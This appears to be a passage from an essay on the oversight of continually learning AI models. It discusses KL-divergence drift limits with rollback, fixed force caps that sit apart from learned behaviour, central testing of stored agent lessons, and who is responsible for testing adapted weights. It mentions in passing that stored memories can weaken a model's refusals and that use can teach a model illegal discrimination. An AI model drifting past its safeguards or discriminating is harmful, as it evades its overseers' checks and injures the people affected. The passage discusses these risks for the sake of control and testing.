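Instead of testing every version, a developer could limit how far the adapted model drifts from the last tested one. The developer would run both models side by side and switch back to the tested one whenever their KL divergence during a task reaches a limit. This needs no test suite, but a limit strict enough to guarantee safety may prevent the system from using much of what it has learned. To guarantee that a 1-in-1,000 failure rate no more than doubles, the divergence over a whole task must stay below 0.0004. Divergence adds up across tokens, so a 1,000-token task would allow an average of only 0.0000004 per token. Developers could still use a looser limit to decide when to run more tests.

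Separating the parts that can change from those that can't seems more promising where a simple rule can prevent the harm. The robot's network could learn how hard to push each door, while a separate, unchanging program limits the force. The limit would protect people whatever the 30 robots learned, just as motors too weak to injure anyone would, and the manufacturer would have to test it only once.

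Such a cap is much harder to write for a language model, because no single number measures whether its advice is honest or its code is secure. Developers can at least keep the changeable part readable. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents with frozen weights could learn from feedback in ordinary work, and that their stored lessons also helped other models. A company could collect such lessons from many agents, test them centrally, and distribute the ones that pass. Since memories of harmless tasks can weaken refusals, the company would have to test the agent with the whole collection loaded, as well as checking each lesson.

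Someone also has to be responsible for testing changes and blocking those that fail. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually teaches a model to discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change without intending it, the company that adapted the model for insurers knows the industry's risks, and the original developer knows most about testing models. If the adapted weights are on the agent's own computer, the developer may be unable to test them or roll them back.
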